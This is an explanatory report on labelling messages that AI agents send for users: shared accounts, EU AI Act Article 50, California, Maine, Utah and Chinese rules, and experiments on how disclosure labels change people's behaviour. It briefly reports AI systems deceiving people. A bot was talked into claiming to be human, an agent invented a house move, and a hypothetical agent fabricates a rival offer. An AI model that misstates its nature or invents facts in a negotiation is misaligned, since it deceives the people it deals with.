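A label on an account applies to everything the account sends. Applying it takes only one decision, and it works well if an agent writes all the messages. If a person and an agent share the account, the label is necessarily wrong for the messages written by one of them.

Suppose Maya lets Errand Co.'s agent run her marketplace account for an hour each evening. The agent sends 60 messages in that hour, and she types 20 over the rest of the day. If the account is labelled as automated, readers will think the agent wrote her 20 messages, and if it isn't, they will think she wrote the agent's 60. Showing the label only while the agent is running doesn't solve this, because a seller may read an evening message the next morning, when the label is gone.

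X requires a developer in this position to describe the automated actions to Maya, get her express consent and stop when she asks. Her login alone doesn't count as consent. These conditions protect Maya, but they don't require anyone to tell recipients that the messages are automated. Under Reddit's policy, app accounts should be used only for the app, so Maya would need a second account for the agent. That would keep the label accurate, but the new account would lack her record of 40 clean purchases, so sellers might ignore it.

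A marketplace can avoid this choice by labelling individual messages, putting "Sent by Maya's AI agent" on the 60 that the agent sent. Like a mail provider, the marketplace can identify these messages itself only if the agent connects with its own access token. Otherwise it has to rely on Errand Co.'s software to declare each one.

A draft that the agent writes and Maya sends is harder to label. "Automated" would be false, because a person decided to send the message. Reddit similarly focuses on whether a real person is behind an account, since people now use AI tools to communicate, and lets its communities set their own standards for AI-generated content. The draft may still contain something the agent invented, like the house move in Anthropic's market, but Maya has had a chance to delete it and can fairly be held to what she sent. As a precedent for marking such messages, when someone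 uses an "inline bot" on Telegram to find a picture, the message appears under that person's name with "via" and the bot's name. The marketplace could similarly show "Maya, via Errand Co.".

The best rule is to label a message as the agent's unless a person saw it before it was sent. If Errand Co.'s app lets Maya approve 50 replies with one tap, she probably hasn't read them, and they should carry the agent's label. The marketplace can't see what was on her screen, so it would have to write this rule into its contract with Errand Co. and check the company's logs when someone complains.

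Companies often share one account between staff and AI agents. A bicycle shop might have an agent answer questions overnight and mechanics answer them during the day. A customer asking whether a cracked frame is safe to ride needs to know who wrote the answer, which an account-wide label such as "This account uses AI agents" would not show. The shop should mark each reply as coming from staff or from the agent, and add a visible line to the conversation when one takes over from the other. On X, where the label means that an account is not "human-run", the shop would do better to keep separate accounts for staff and the agent, and link the agent's account to the staff one.

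Once readers are used to seeing labels on messages written by AI agents, they will probably assume that a person wrote any message without one. An agent's message that is mistakenly left unlabelled therefore misleads them more than it would on a platform with no labels. A platform that can't reliably tell an agent's messages from those of the person it acts for should label the whole account instead, with wording such as "An AI agent may write some of these messages".

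### How much a missing label tells the reader

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, agents run 50,000 of them, and the platform labels 80% of the agents and none of the people.

labelled agents = 0.80 × 50,000 = 40,000

unlabelled agents = 50,000 − 40,000 = 10,000

unlabelled accounts = 1,000,000 − 40,000 = 960,000

share of agents among unlabelled accounts = 10,000 ÷ 960,000 ≈ 1%

The labels reduce the chance that a randomly chosen unlabelled account belongs to an agent from 5% to about 1%.

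However, readers encounter messages more often than randomly chosen accounts, and agents can write a lot of them. If each unlabelled agent sends 100 messages a day and each person sends five, the agents send 17% of the messages from unlabelled accounts (1,000,000 of 5,750,000), even though they hold only 1% of those accounts.

The calculation also assumes that the platform never labels a person by mistake. If the platform relied on a detector that caught 80% of agents and wrongly flagged 1% of people, it would label 9,500 people along with the 40,000 agents, and almost one label in five would be false. Platforms therefore have a good reason to let the owner of a flagged account respond before labelling it.

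Of the 50,000 agents, 10,000 remain unlabelled, and a swindler's agent is especially likely to be among them because the fraud may depend on passing for a person. Its operator won't declare it, will avoid the bot interface if that brings a label, and has more reason than anyone else to defeat the detector. Other unlabelled agents belong to hobbyists who never found the setting, or to operators who couldn't meet the platform's conditions.

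If 5,000 of the 50,000 agents are fraudulent and none of them gets a label, all 40,000 labels go to honest agents, leaving 5,000 honest and 5,000 fraudulent agents unlabelled. Fraudulent agents then make up 50% of unlabelled agents, compared with 10% of all agents. The chance that an unlabelled account belongs to a fraudulent agent is 5,000 in 960,000, or 0.52%, up from 0.50% for any account before labelling.

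In this example, the seller learns a good deal about honest agents from the labels but gets no protection from fraudulent ones. A platform can check how close it is to this situation by counting how many of the agent accounts it has banned for fraud had a label at the time. The 80% figure can't show this, because a platform can reach it by signing up only honest operators.

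## Meeting the legal duty to say that an agent is an AI

Until recently, an operator that left its agent unlabelled mostly risked losing its platform account. Since 2 August 2026, regulators in the European Union can also fine the operator. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with an AI. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, makes exceptions for some police work and for cases where it is obvious that the system is an AI.

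Article 50(1) doesn't mention agents. The main source on how it applies to them is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But regulators will probably follow the guidelines, since the Commission wrote them partly for regulators.

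The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its transparency guidelines in July but postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready. The download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), was last updated on 5 November and has the guidelines in 23 languages. An operator that needs to quote them should use the version in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legal texts.

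### Who has to inform the seller

The duty falls on the provider, which is the company, person or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. In the bicycle sale, the provider is Errand Co., even if it built its agent on another company's model. The duty also covers an American provider if people in the EU receive its agent's messages, although incidental or unforeseeable use there is not enough by itself.

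Maya has no duty under Article 50. The Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. If she regularly resold bicycles for profit, she would be a deployer, but she still wouldn't have to tell sellers about the agent, because deployers' duties under Article 50 concern deepfakes, published text on matters of public interest, and systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric data.

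A bicycle shop that uses Errand Co.'s agent is in the same position as Maya the reseller, unless the shop modifies the agent and runs it under its own name, which would make the shop a provider. Errand Co. remains responsible whoever uses its agent, so it shouldn't let customers turn the notice off.

The duty is less clear for a hobbyist who builds an agent and runs it at home. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from Article 50, and the exclusion for personal use covers only deployers. The Commission's example of someone who builds a system for their own use is a company or public authority, so a hobbyist might or might not count as a provider.

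The marketplace has no duty under Article 50 if it only passes messages on. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve labels on AI-generated content, but the marketplace would not break Article 50 by cutting the words "AI agent" from its phone notifications. Other laws might still apply, such as the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission fined X over its blue check marks.

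### Four conditions, two exceptions and the fines

Article 50(1) applies only if all four of these conditions are met:

1. The system is an AI system. An out-of-office reply or a rule-based quick answer doesn't count.
2. Its provider intends it to interact with people, so that information or actions go both ways. One message and one reply are enough, and the AI may write first.
3. The interaction is direct, with no person in between who passes on what the AI produced.
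4. The other party is a human being. Someone who answers on behalf of a company counts.

Errand Co.'s agent meets all four when it offers the seller $180.

The exception for obvious cases depends on what an average, reasonably well-informed and attentive member of the audience would notice. The Commission reads it narrowly and wants almost no doubt to remain. It isn't enough that most people know chatbots exist. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use would qualify, as would a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. Errand Co. can't rely on this exception because its agent writes under a human name and anyone can sell on a marketplace, including elderly people and others who may find an AI hard to recognise.

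The police exception covers, for example, an undercover AI agent authorised by law. A chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still say that it is an AI.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. If Errand Co. is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, it can be fined at most €600,000. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million.

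National market surveillance authorities, which also check that other products follow EU rules, do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office is responsible if the same company provides both the agent and its underlying model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so the seller could report Errand Co.

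### What the agent has to disclose

The Commission wants agents to disclose that they are artificial (the claim of kind) and on whose behalf they act (the claim of principal). The claim of principal has a weaker legal basis, because Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI. A provider that left out the principal could argue that the guidelines go further than the law, and no court has settled the point. Including the principal would cost Errand Co. less than testing that argument.

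The guidelines don't specify how precisely an agent must identify its principal. "Acting for Maya R." is probably enough on a marketplace where sellers know buyers only by account name. X's label might not be enough, because the managing account it links to may belong to the operator rather than the principal.

A provider often can't predict whom its agent will meet. Errand Co. may know that its agent will contact sellers, but not which sellers use agents of their own. When a provider can't tell, the Commission wants it to build and instruct the agent to say that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to Maya at important steps, such as when she authorises a purchase or when it reports back.

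One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough for each person. If the seller's husband takes over the conversation, the agent has to inform him as well. It must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. Sensitive subjects such as health or financial advice are likely to need reminders.

The Commission lists several methods that don't satisfy the duty by themselves. The table applies them to the bicycle sale and adds a notice that probably would satisfy it.

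| What Errand Co. might provide | Enough by itself? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A watermark or metadata | No | The seller can't see it when she reads the offer. |
| The name "Errand Assistant" | No | An assistant can be a person. |
| A paragraph in its terms and conditions | No | She is unlikely to read them. |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No | It doesn't tell her which messages come from an AI. |
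| "This system uses LLMs" | No | It names a technology (large language models) without explaining that she is dealing with a machine. |
| "AI agent acting for Maya R." above the first message | Probably yes | She can see it, and it covers both kind and principal. |

A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't meet the duty, for the same reason that the watermark doesn't, even though it gives the marketplace much better evidence than a line of text. Relying on a platform's label, such as Slack's "APP" tag, is also risky, so Errand Co. should put its own notice in the message.

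Software should automatically add the notice that an agent is an AI, because a language model may not follow an instruction to disclose this itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) describes a customer service bot from the company Bland AI that took part in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but it was easily persuaded to say it was human.

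### The Commission's example of an agent's email

One of the Commission's examples of a suitable notice is an AI label at the top of an email that an AI agent generates and sends to a person. The example illustrates the duty in Article 50(1) to tell people that they are interacting with an AI. Readers could easily mistake it for an example of one of two other duties in Article 50 that concern text.

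Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. An agent's email normally needs this mark as well as the visible label, which is for the seller. Providers whose systems were already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December that year to add the marks, but they had no grace period for the visible label.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. It doesn't apply to Maya's email, because private correspondence isn't published.

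### Three cases

Suppose Errand Co.'s agent answers the seller's emails from Maya's mailbox while Maya is asleep. Article 50(1) applies because an AI is corresponding directly with a person. The email checks won't reveal the agent, so the label has to be in the message itself, for example "AI agent writing for Maya R." as the first line. A signature at the bottom would be riskier, because the seller would read the whole email before learning that an AI wrote it.

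If the agent only drafts the email, and Maya reads it and sends it, Article 50(1) doesn't apply, because the seller is corresponding with Maya. The Commission's condition is that a person has properly reviewed the AI's text and sends it as the main party to the conversation. The possibility of human review doesn't count, so approving a batch of drafts unread wouldn't be enough.

The Commission doesn't say how carefully someone must review a private message. For published text under Article 50(4), it requires someone to examine the substance, and checking the spelling isn't enough. By that standard, Maya should at least check the price, the collection time and anything the draft says about her. Errand Co. still has to give the draft a machine-readable mark, because Article 50(2) covers generated text no matter who sends it. It doesn't have to if the AI only made small corrections to what Maya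 had written.

When people and an AI both write in a conversation, the Commission wants a notice for the specific messages the AI generated. An account-wide label such as "An AI agent may write some of these messages" would therefore probably not meet the provider's duty.

If the seller also has an agent, the two agents might settle on $180 without any person reading their messages. Neither Article 50(1) nor the marking duty covers messages that only machines process. However, Errand Co. can use this exemption only if it knows that no person will read the offer. On a marketplace where most sellers are people, its agent should include the notice in every opening offer. Another agent can easily ignore the extra line.

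The exemption also ends when a person becomes involved. If the seller's agent shows her the $180 offer and asks whether to accept, it is interacting with her and has to identify itself as an AI. The Commission says an agent should also do this when it relies on another AI's output. But this disclosure covers only the seller's own agent. Her app should add that the offer came from the buyer's agent, because she might otherwise assume that Maya made it.

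### California's law against deceptive bots

California's bot law, in effect since 2019, works very differently. It binds any person who uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. That could be Errand Co., Maya or both, because the law doesn't exclude private users. A clear and conspicuous statement that the account is a bot removes liability.

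However, the law applies only if the person using the bot intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. They must also be trying to encourage a sale or purchase or to influence a vote. If Errand Co.'s agent poses as Maya but makes a genuine offer of $180, it is hard to say that anyone has lied about the content, so the law probably doesn't forbid this, although Article 50(1) does.

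Suppose the agent also invents a rival seller who wants only $150. The real seller has been deceived about the content, but someone still has to prove that a person intended the deception. If the model made up the rival on its own, as one of Anthropic's agents made up a house move, Maya and Errand Co. may both have been unaware of it. A law that depends on intent is poorly suited to software that can deceive people without being told to.

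The legal definition of a bot may also exclude some accounts that a person and an agent share. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. In the shared account where the agent sends 60 messages a day and Maya types 20, the agent writes 75% of the messages. A court might well find that this isn't "substantially all", in which case the law wouldn't cover the account.

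Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers small websites. Richard Swartz, in an article for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers (ABTL, 2019), reads it as covering only bots on social media platforms with at least 10 million users, which would leave out bots on retail sites. That number comes from the law's definition of an "online platform", a site with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users for most of the past year. But the ban itself uses the word "online", which the law defines as any public-facing website or app. The term "online platform" appears in a different provision, which exempts platforms' service providers from any duty under the law (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, 2026). The broader reading fits the text better, so an operator should assume that the law covers sites of any size.

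AB 410 would have closed most of these gaps. As introduced in 2025, it required every bot, whatever its purpose, to disclose itself before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. It also extended the definition of a bot to accounts whose posts come from generative AI. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, and the 2019 law remains in force. A narrower California law will require large businesses to disclose their AI chatbots from 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026).

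### Other American states

Maine's rule is simpler than California's and doesn't require proof of intent. Anyone who uses a bot in trade or commerce with a consumer must clearly disclose that the consumer isn't dealing with a human, if the bot might otherwise mislead people (DLA Piper, 2026). The rule suits a shop's sales agent better than Maya's purchase of a bicycle from another private person, because the seller may not count as a consumer.

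In Utah, a business generally has to disclose that it is using AI if a consumer asks. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* adds that higher-risk interactions in regulated occupations, such as health or legal services, need a prominent disclosure even if nobody asks. A business's AI agent would therefore not have to identify itself to a seller of used goods unless the seller asked.

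Most newer state laws are about companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve such laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Tobey and colleagues gave 2027 as the start for the rest, but *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* dates Connecticut's to 1 October 2026.

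These laws can be stricter about disclosure than EU law. Most require it only if a reasonable person might be misled, but ZwillGen lists five states that require it regardless: Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Those five and Connecticut also require a reminder every three hours. These laws are unlikely to cover Errand Co.'s agent, which talks to a seller only to negotiate over a bicycle. Washington's law, for instance, excludes systems used only for customer service or productivity, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). An operator that adds shopping to an AI companion should check each state's law.

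### China's rules for labelling content

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, focus on the content an AI produces. They require an explicit label that people can see, such as a line of text or a notice in the app around a chatbot's reply. They also require an implicit label in the file's metadata, which includes the name or code of the company that provided the AI service.

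The Chinese measures impose duties on platforms, unlike the EU's Article 50 and California's bot law. Users must declare AI-generated content they publish, and platforms must check the metadata of content they distribute. If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform must tell readers. If there is no label but the user declares the content as AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected. These rules fit public posts better than private bargaining, and a plain text message may have no file metadata to check.

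An AI service may also supply content without a visible label if the user asks. The service must first make the user responsible for labelling, and must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. A Chinese counterpart of Errand Co. could therefore pass much of the responsibility to Maya, which Article 50(1) doesn't allow.

| Rule | Who must act | When | Must the notice name the principal? |
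|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | The provider | When an AI deals directly with a person, unless this is obvious | Not in the Act, but the Commission's guidelines call for it |
| California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot | When they intend to deceive someone in a sale or election | No |
| Maine | Whoever uses a bot in trade with consumers | When consumers might take it for a human | No |
| Utah | The business using the AI | When a consumer asks, or from the start in some high-risk services | No |
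| China's labelling measures | The AI service, the platform and the user who publishes | When AI-generated content reaches the public | No |

### No duty to prove the statement

None of these rules requires a verifiable credential. An operator can comply with a sentence that any program or person could type, without an agent ID, a signed grant from the principal or a check by the marketplace. The Commission comes closest to asking for a credential when it mentions agents that disclose their identity in a verifiable way "to the extent feasible", and suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store proof of an agent's identity and permissions. It presents this as one of several options, including a plain label.

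A swindler's agent can therefore open with "AI agent acting for Maya R." and appear to comply, even though Maya has never heard of it. The notice might even make the offer more convincing, because it suggests that the operator follows the law. The marketplace could reduce this risk by showing "says it acts for Maya R." until it has verified a signed grant from her, and "authorised by Maya R." after that.

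## Testing what people do when they see an AI label

The notice "AI agent acting for Maya R." may satisfy Article 50 and still make no difference to the seller. She might overlook it on a small screen. She might read it and assume that the marketplace has checked who Maya is. Or she might understand it and sell the bicycle for $180, as she would have done anyway. A test of a label therefore has to measure separately whether people notice it, understand it and act differently because of it.

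Researchers usually measure whether people notice a label by asking them afterwards what they saw. Some people guess, so researchers also need to ask a group that saw no label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 29.5% of such a group said they had seen one. Eye tracking doesn't depend on memory. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 30 people for *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* and found that they looked at labelled faces in more and shorter glances than unlabelled ones. This shows that a label attracts attention, but not that people understand it. To test understanding, researchers have to ask people what the label claims and what it leaves open. They also need to test behaviour by giving people a choice with consequences, because people can lose trust in a machine and still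 do what it suggests.

### A label that told people what they already knew

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They recruited 1,500 UK adults, who each rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that goal. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the disclosure on the screen varied.

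| Group | People | Disclosure | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 509 | None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | A card before the chat and a banner during it: the other party is an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent | 497 | The same card, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions and its orders to hide its goal. The banner also mentioned the goal. | 6.3 points |

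The AI label didn't measurably reduce persuasion. A study that is too small can miss a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any effect below 3.7 points as negligible. They estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which rules out an effect above that limit. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% recalled it, so few had overlooked it. The most likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said they had been.

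Disclosing the chatbot's intent roughly halved its influence. People who saw the disclosure mentally argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure worked, because people saw the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal all together. It also can't show whether a label stops people from starting a conversation, because participants had to complete two rounds.

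For Errand Co., a comparable disclosure might be "This agent has instructions to get the lowest price it can". Most sellers already assume this about any buyer, so the disclosure might add as little as the AI label did here. Disclosing that Errand Co. earns a commission on each sale would tell Maya something she didn't know, and might change how much she relies on the agent's advice.

### Warnings about flattery and awards from a bot

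In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on a chatbot instructed to treat users' behaviour as justified. In their June 2026 experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with the chatbot. One group saw no label. A second saw the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

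The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and rate it as less objective, but didn't reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. A marketplace that only asked sellers whether they trusted the agent would have judged such a warning a success. The warnings may still have had a meaningful effect on people's belief that they were in the right. The researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest, and the data are compatible with the two warnings reducing that belief by up to 0.19 and 0.20.

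People on Reddit reacted differently to a bot than to a person, although little was at stake. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), research accounts gave awards worth $1 to users who had written a post or comment. Some of the messages sent with the awards began "Hi, Reddit stranger" and others "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Including a control group that got no award, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

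Recipients were more likely to send a private reply to the apparent human than to the bot. The awards didn't make people more active, and those who won the bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than the control group. The lottery result is weak evidence because Oda and colleagues reported uncorrected p-values, although they had planned to correct for the number of comparisons. The smaller of its two p-values is 0.009, and correcting only for the eight comparisons with the control group would raise it to 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

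### Two experiments from 2019

The best-known evidence that disclosure hurts operators comes from a study of sales calls by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019). *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* analysed calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, who were randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7% compared with the undisclosed chatbot. The experiment also varied when the chatbot disclosed itself, and later disclosure reduced purchases less, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Operators in the EU can't delay disclosure in this way, because the notice has to come before the first exchange.

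The other experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with a person or a bot. They told half the players the truth about their partner and lied to the other half. Bots presented as people got more cooperation than real people did. Disclosure reduced cooperation with the bots by about ten percentage points, which eliminated their advantage. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

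### Why the results differ

The main difference is probably whether the label told people something they didn't already know. Someone who hears a fluent voice on the phone has little reason to suspect a machine, and a player who sees only the moves in a game can't identify one. But nearly everyone in the persuasion experiment recognised the chatbot without being told. The bicycle seller sees a human name and a question about Saturday, so like the 2019 customers, she has little reason to suspect a machine.

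The tasks differ too. A reader can judge an argument for a policy without relying on its author, but a buyer or a partner in a game depends on what the other side knows and will do. Customers in the sales experiment thought the disclosed chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They were also deciding whether to spend their own money, while survey respondents risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy.

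Familiarity with AI may also matter. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers with prior AI experience, and some later results are milder. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice bot call 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Disclosure reduced the chance of a response by only about 11%, but the drivers already worked with the platform, which could explain the smaller effect just as well. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma who could exchange messages every round cooperated about eight percentage points more with an AI than with a person, though the chance to talk may explain this better than the study's later date.

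A November 2026 experiment is good evidence that the penalty persists. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, with real money at stake. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Everyone was human, but some players were labelled as AI on the others' screens. In mixed groups, the "AI" players earned about 18% less per round. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers gave 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

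This experiment is the closest of these to the bicycle sale, because a seller with several interested buyers can also choose whom to deal with. It also tested delegation, and the gap was £0.16 per round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.15 when they described it as acting for a human. Naming Maya on the label may therefore not protect her from a worse deal. Godazgar and colleagues couldn't quite rule out that delegation makes a small difference, and real agents may bargain differently from the people who stood in for them. Still, if honest labels lead to worse deals, operators have a reason to avoid them, and a marketplace should find out whether its own label has this effect.

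The wording of an AI label can matter as much as its presence. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid for a prize of 100 points in an auction where the loser also pays. They varied the description of the opponent separately from the actual opponent, and every description was true. The words "an AI" had no detectable effect. Telling people that the opponent might be an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered the median price by 8.8 points, and telling them it might be a human raised it by 6.7. A label that describes an agent as a skilled bargainer could therefore change a negotiation in ways that the label "AI agent" does not.

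### What labels do to everything without one

When a platform labels only some items, people also draw conclusions about the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with warnings on false news headlines. In the second study, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Without warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped "FALSE", people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. This happened even though the instructions explained that unstamped headlines might not have been checked.

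Such an inference can be rational, but the seller may be wrong about how many agents the marketplace labels. If 20 of every 100 buyers are agents and she thinks it labels 18 of them, she will be about 98% sure that an unlabelled buyer is a person (80 ÷ 82). If it labels only six, the correct figure is about 85% (80 ÷ 94). Her error comes from a mistaken belief about coverage, so the marketplace should publish an honest estimate of how many agents it misses.

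In the headline study, the effect disappeared when researchers also stamped some true headlines "TRUE", because readers could then tell that an unstamped headline hadn't been checked. A marketplace could similarly mark buyers it has confirmed to be people, if it had a reliable way to check.

Labels can also make people suspicious. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to rate how trustworthy Airbnb hosts were from their profiles, all written by humans. One group believed that the hosts had written all the profiles, and another believed that an AI had. Both groups' ratings averaged 66.6 out of 100. But when people believed that hosts had written some profiles and an AI had written others, they mistrusted hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or merely seemed to be. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial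 humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), other researchers have since found the effect in chats, online dating and email. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) applies the idea to Amazon, where buyers can't check how a book was written and may suspect any title. On the bicycle marketplace, a buyer who writes unusually polished messages could lose deals because labels on other accounts have made sellers watch for machines. The implied truth effect would help the same buyer, and finding out which effect is stronger on a given site requires a test.

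### From labelled content to labelled accounts

Most research on AI labels concerns content such as articles, pictures and posts, and the results are mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects, and cites earlier experiments that found no significant effect on credibility or quality. Studies should also separate the effect of the label from the effect of the AI's work. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general penalty for AI-altered posts when readers saw no label.

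The reasoning behind the implied truth effect should also apply to accounts, since a missing label is informative if readers believe that the platform looks for agents. The size of the effect will probably differ. A headline is already true or false when someone reads it, but a seller who accepts an offer depends on what the buyer does next, including whether anyone turns up with the money. An account label also stays in view throughout a negotiation, while the seller can learn from the agent's behaviour. The Airbnb study is a closer comparison because a profile represents someone the reader might do business with, but even there the AI had supposedly written only the text and the host would still be human.

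The bargaining and cooperation experiments are better guides to how people will react to an agent label because participants in them dealt with a labelled partner. But none of the experiments described here involved a labelled AI agent making an offer to a real seller, so a marketplace can't rely on their figures and has to run its own test.

### A test protocol for a new agent label

Suppose the marketplace wants to test the label "AI agent acting for Maya R." It can't lawfully show EU sellers real agents without a label just to create a comparison group, so it should begin with a mock marketplace. It should recruit volunteers who have sold used goods, tell all of them that some buyers may be AI agents, and randomly assign each volunteer to a group. Each volunteer receives three offers for a bicycle, one of which is the offer being tested.

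| Group | Who writes the test offer | Label on the test offer | Labels on other agents' offers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | None | None | Baseline |
| 2 | An agent | None | None | With group 1: the effect of how the agent bargains |
| 3 | An agent | "AI agent" | "AI agent" | With group 2: the effect of labelling agents |
| 4 | An agent | "AI agent acting for Maya R." | "AI agent" | With group 3: the effect of naming the principal |
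| 5 | A person | None | "AI agent" | With group 1: the side effect on unlabelled people |

The main measure should be something the seller does, such as the price she accepts, and her payment for taking part should depend on it. A second measure could be whether she gives her home address before the buyer has paid, since a label that makes people careless about unlabelled strangers would be dangerous. The marketplace should choose both measures in advance, because if it tests 20 outcomes, one will probably look significant by chance.

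Questions about the label come after the sale, because asking them earlier would draw attention to it. Pennycook and colleagues had this problem in their first study, where people rated each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. Sellers should first describe in their own words anything they noticed about the buyer, and then answer these questions, each with "I can't tell from this page" among the options:

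1. Who wrote the messages, a person or an AI?
2. Who will own the bicycle after the sale?
3. Has the marketplace checked Maya's identity?
4. Has Maya agreed to this price?
5. Is a buyer without a label certainly a person?

For group 4, the right answers are "an AI" and "Maya" to the first two questions, "I can't tell from this page" to the next two, and "no" to the last. The third and fourth questions test whether people read too much into the label, a mistake that surveys about verification badges also measure. If many sellers in group 4 believe that the marketplace has checked Maya's identity, the wording needs to change even if prices stay the same.

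The marketplace also has to decide how small an effect it cares about, which determines how many people it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, divided by the standard deviation of the prices. If accepted prices have a standard deviation of $20 and the marketplace wants to detect a difference of $3, *d* is 0.15 and each group needs about 700 people, the number that Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. To detect a difference of $4, each group needs about 390.

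Before claiming that the label costs buyers nothing, the marketplace should check that the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect on price lies between −$3 and +$3. An interval from −$1 to +$2 would support the claim. An interval from −$6 to +$1 includes zero but wouldn't rule out a loss of up to $6 to sellers, so the marketplace would need more volunteers. This check usually takes a larger sample than the formula gives, so the marketplace should plan for it from the start. It can then compare the best wordings on the live site, where every agent has a label, and repeat the comparison a few months later to see whether sellers have stopped noticing the labels.

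## Why verification badges mislead when they are reused for a new purpose

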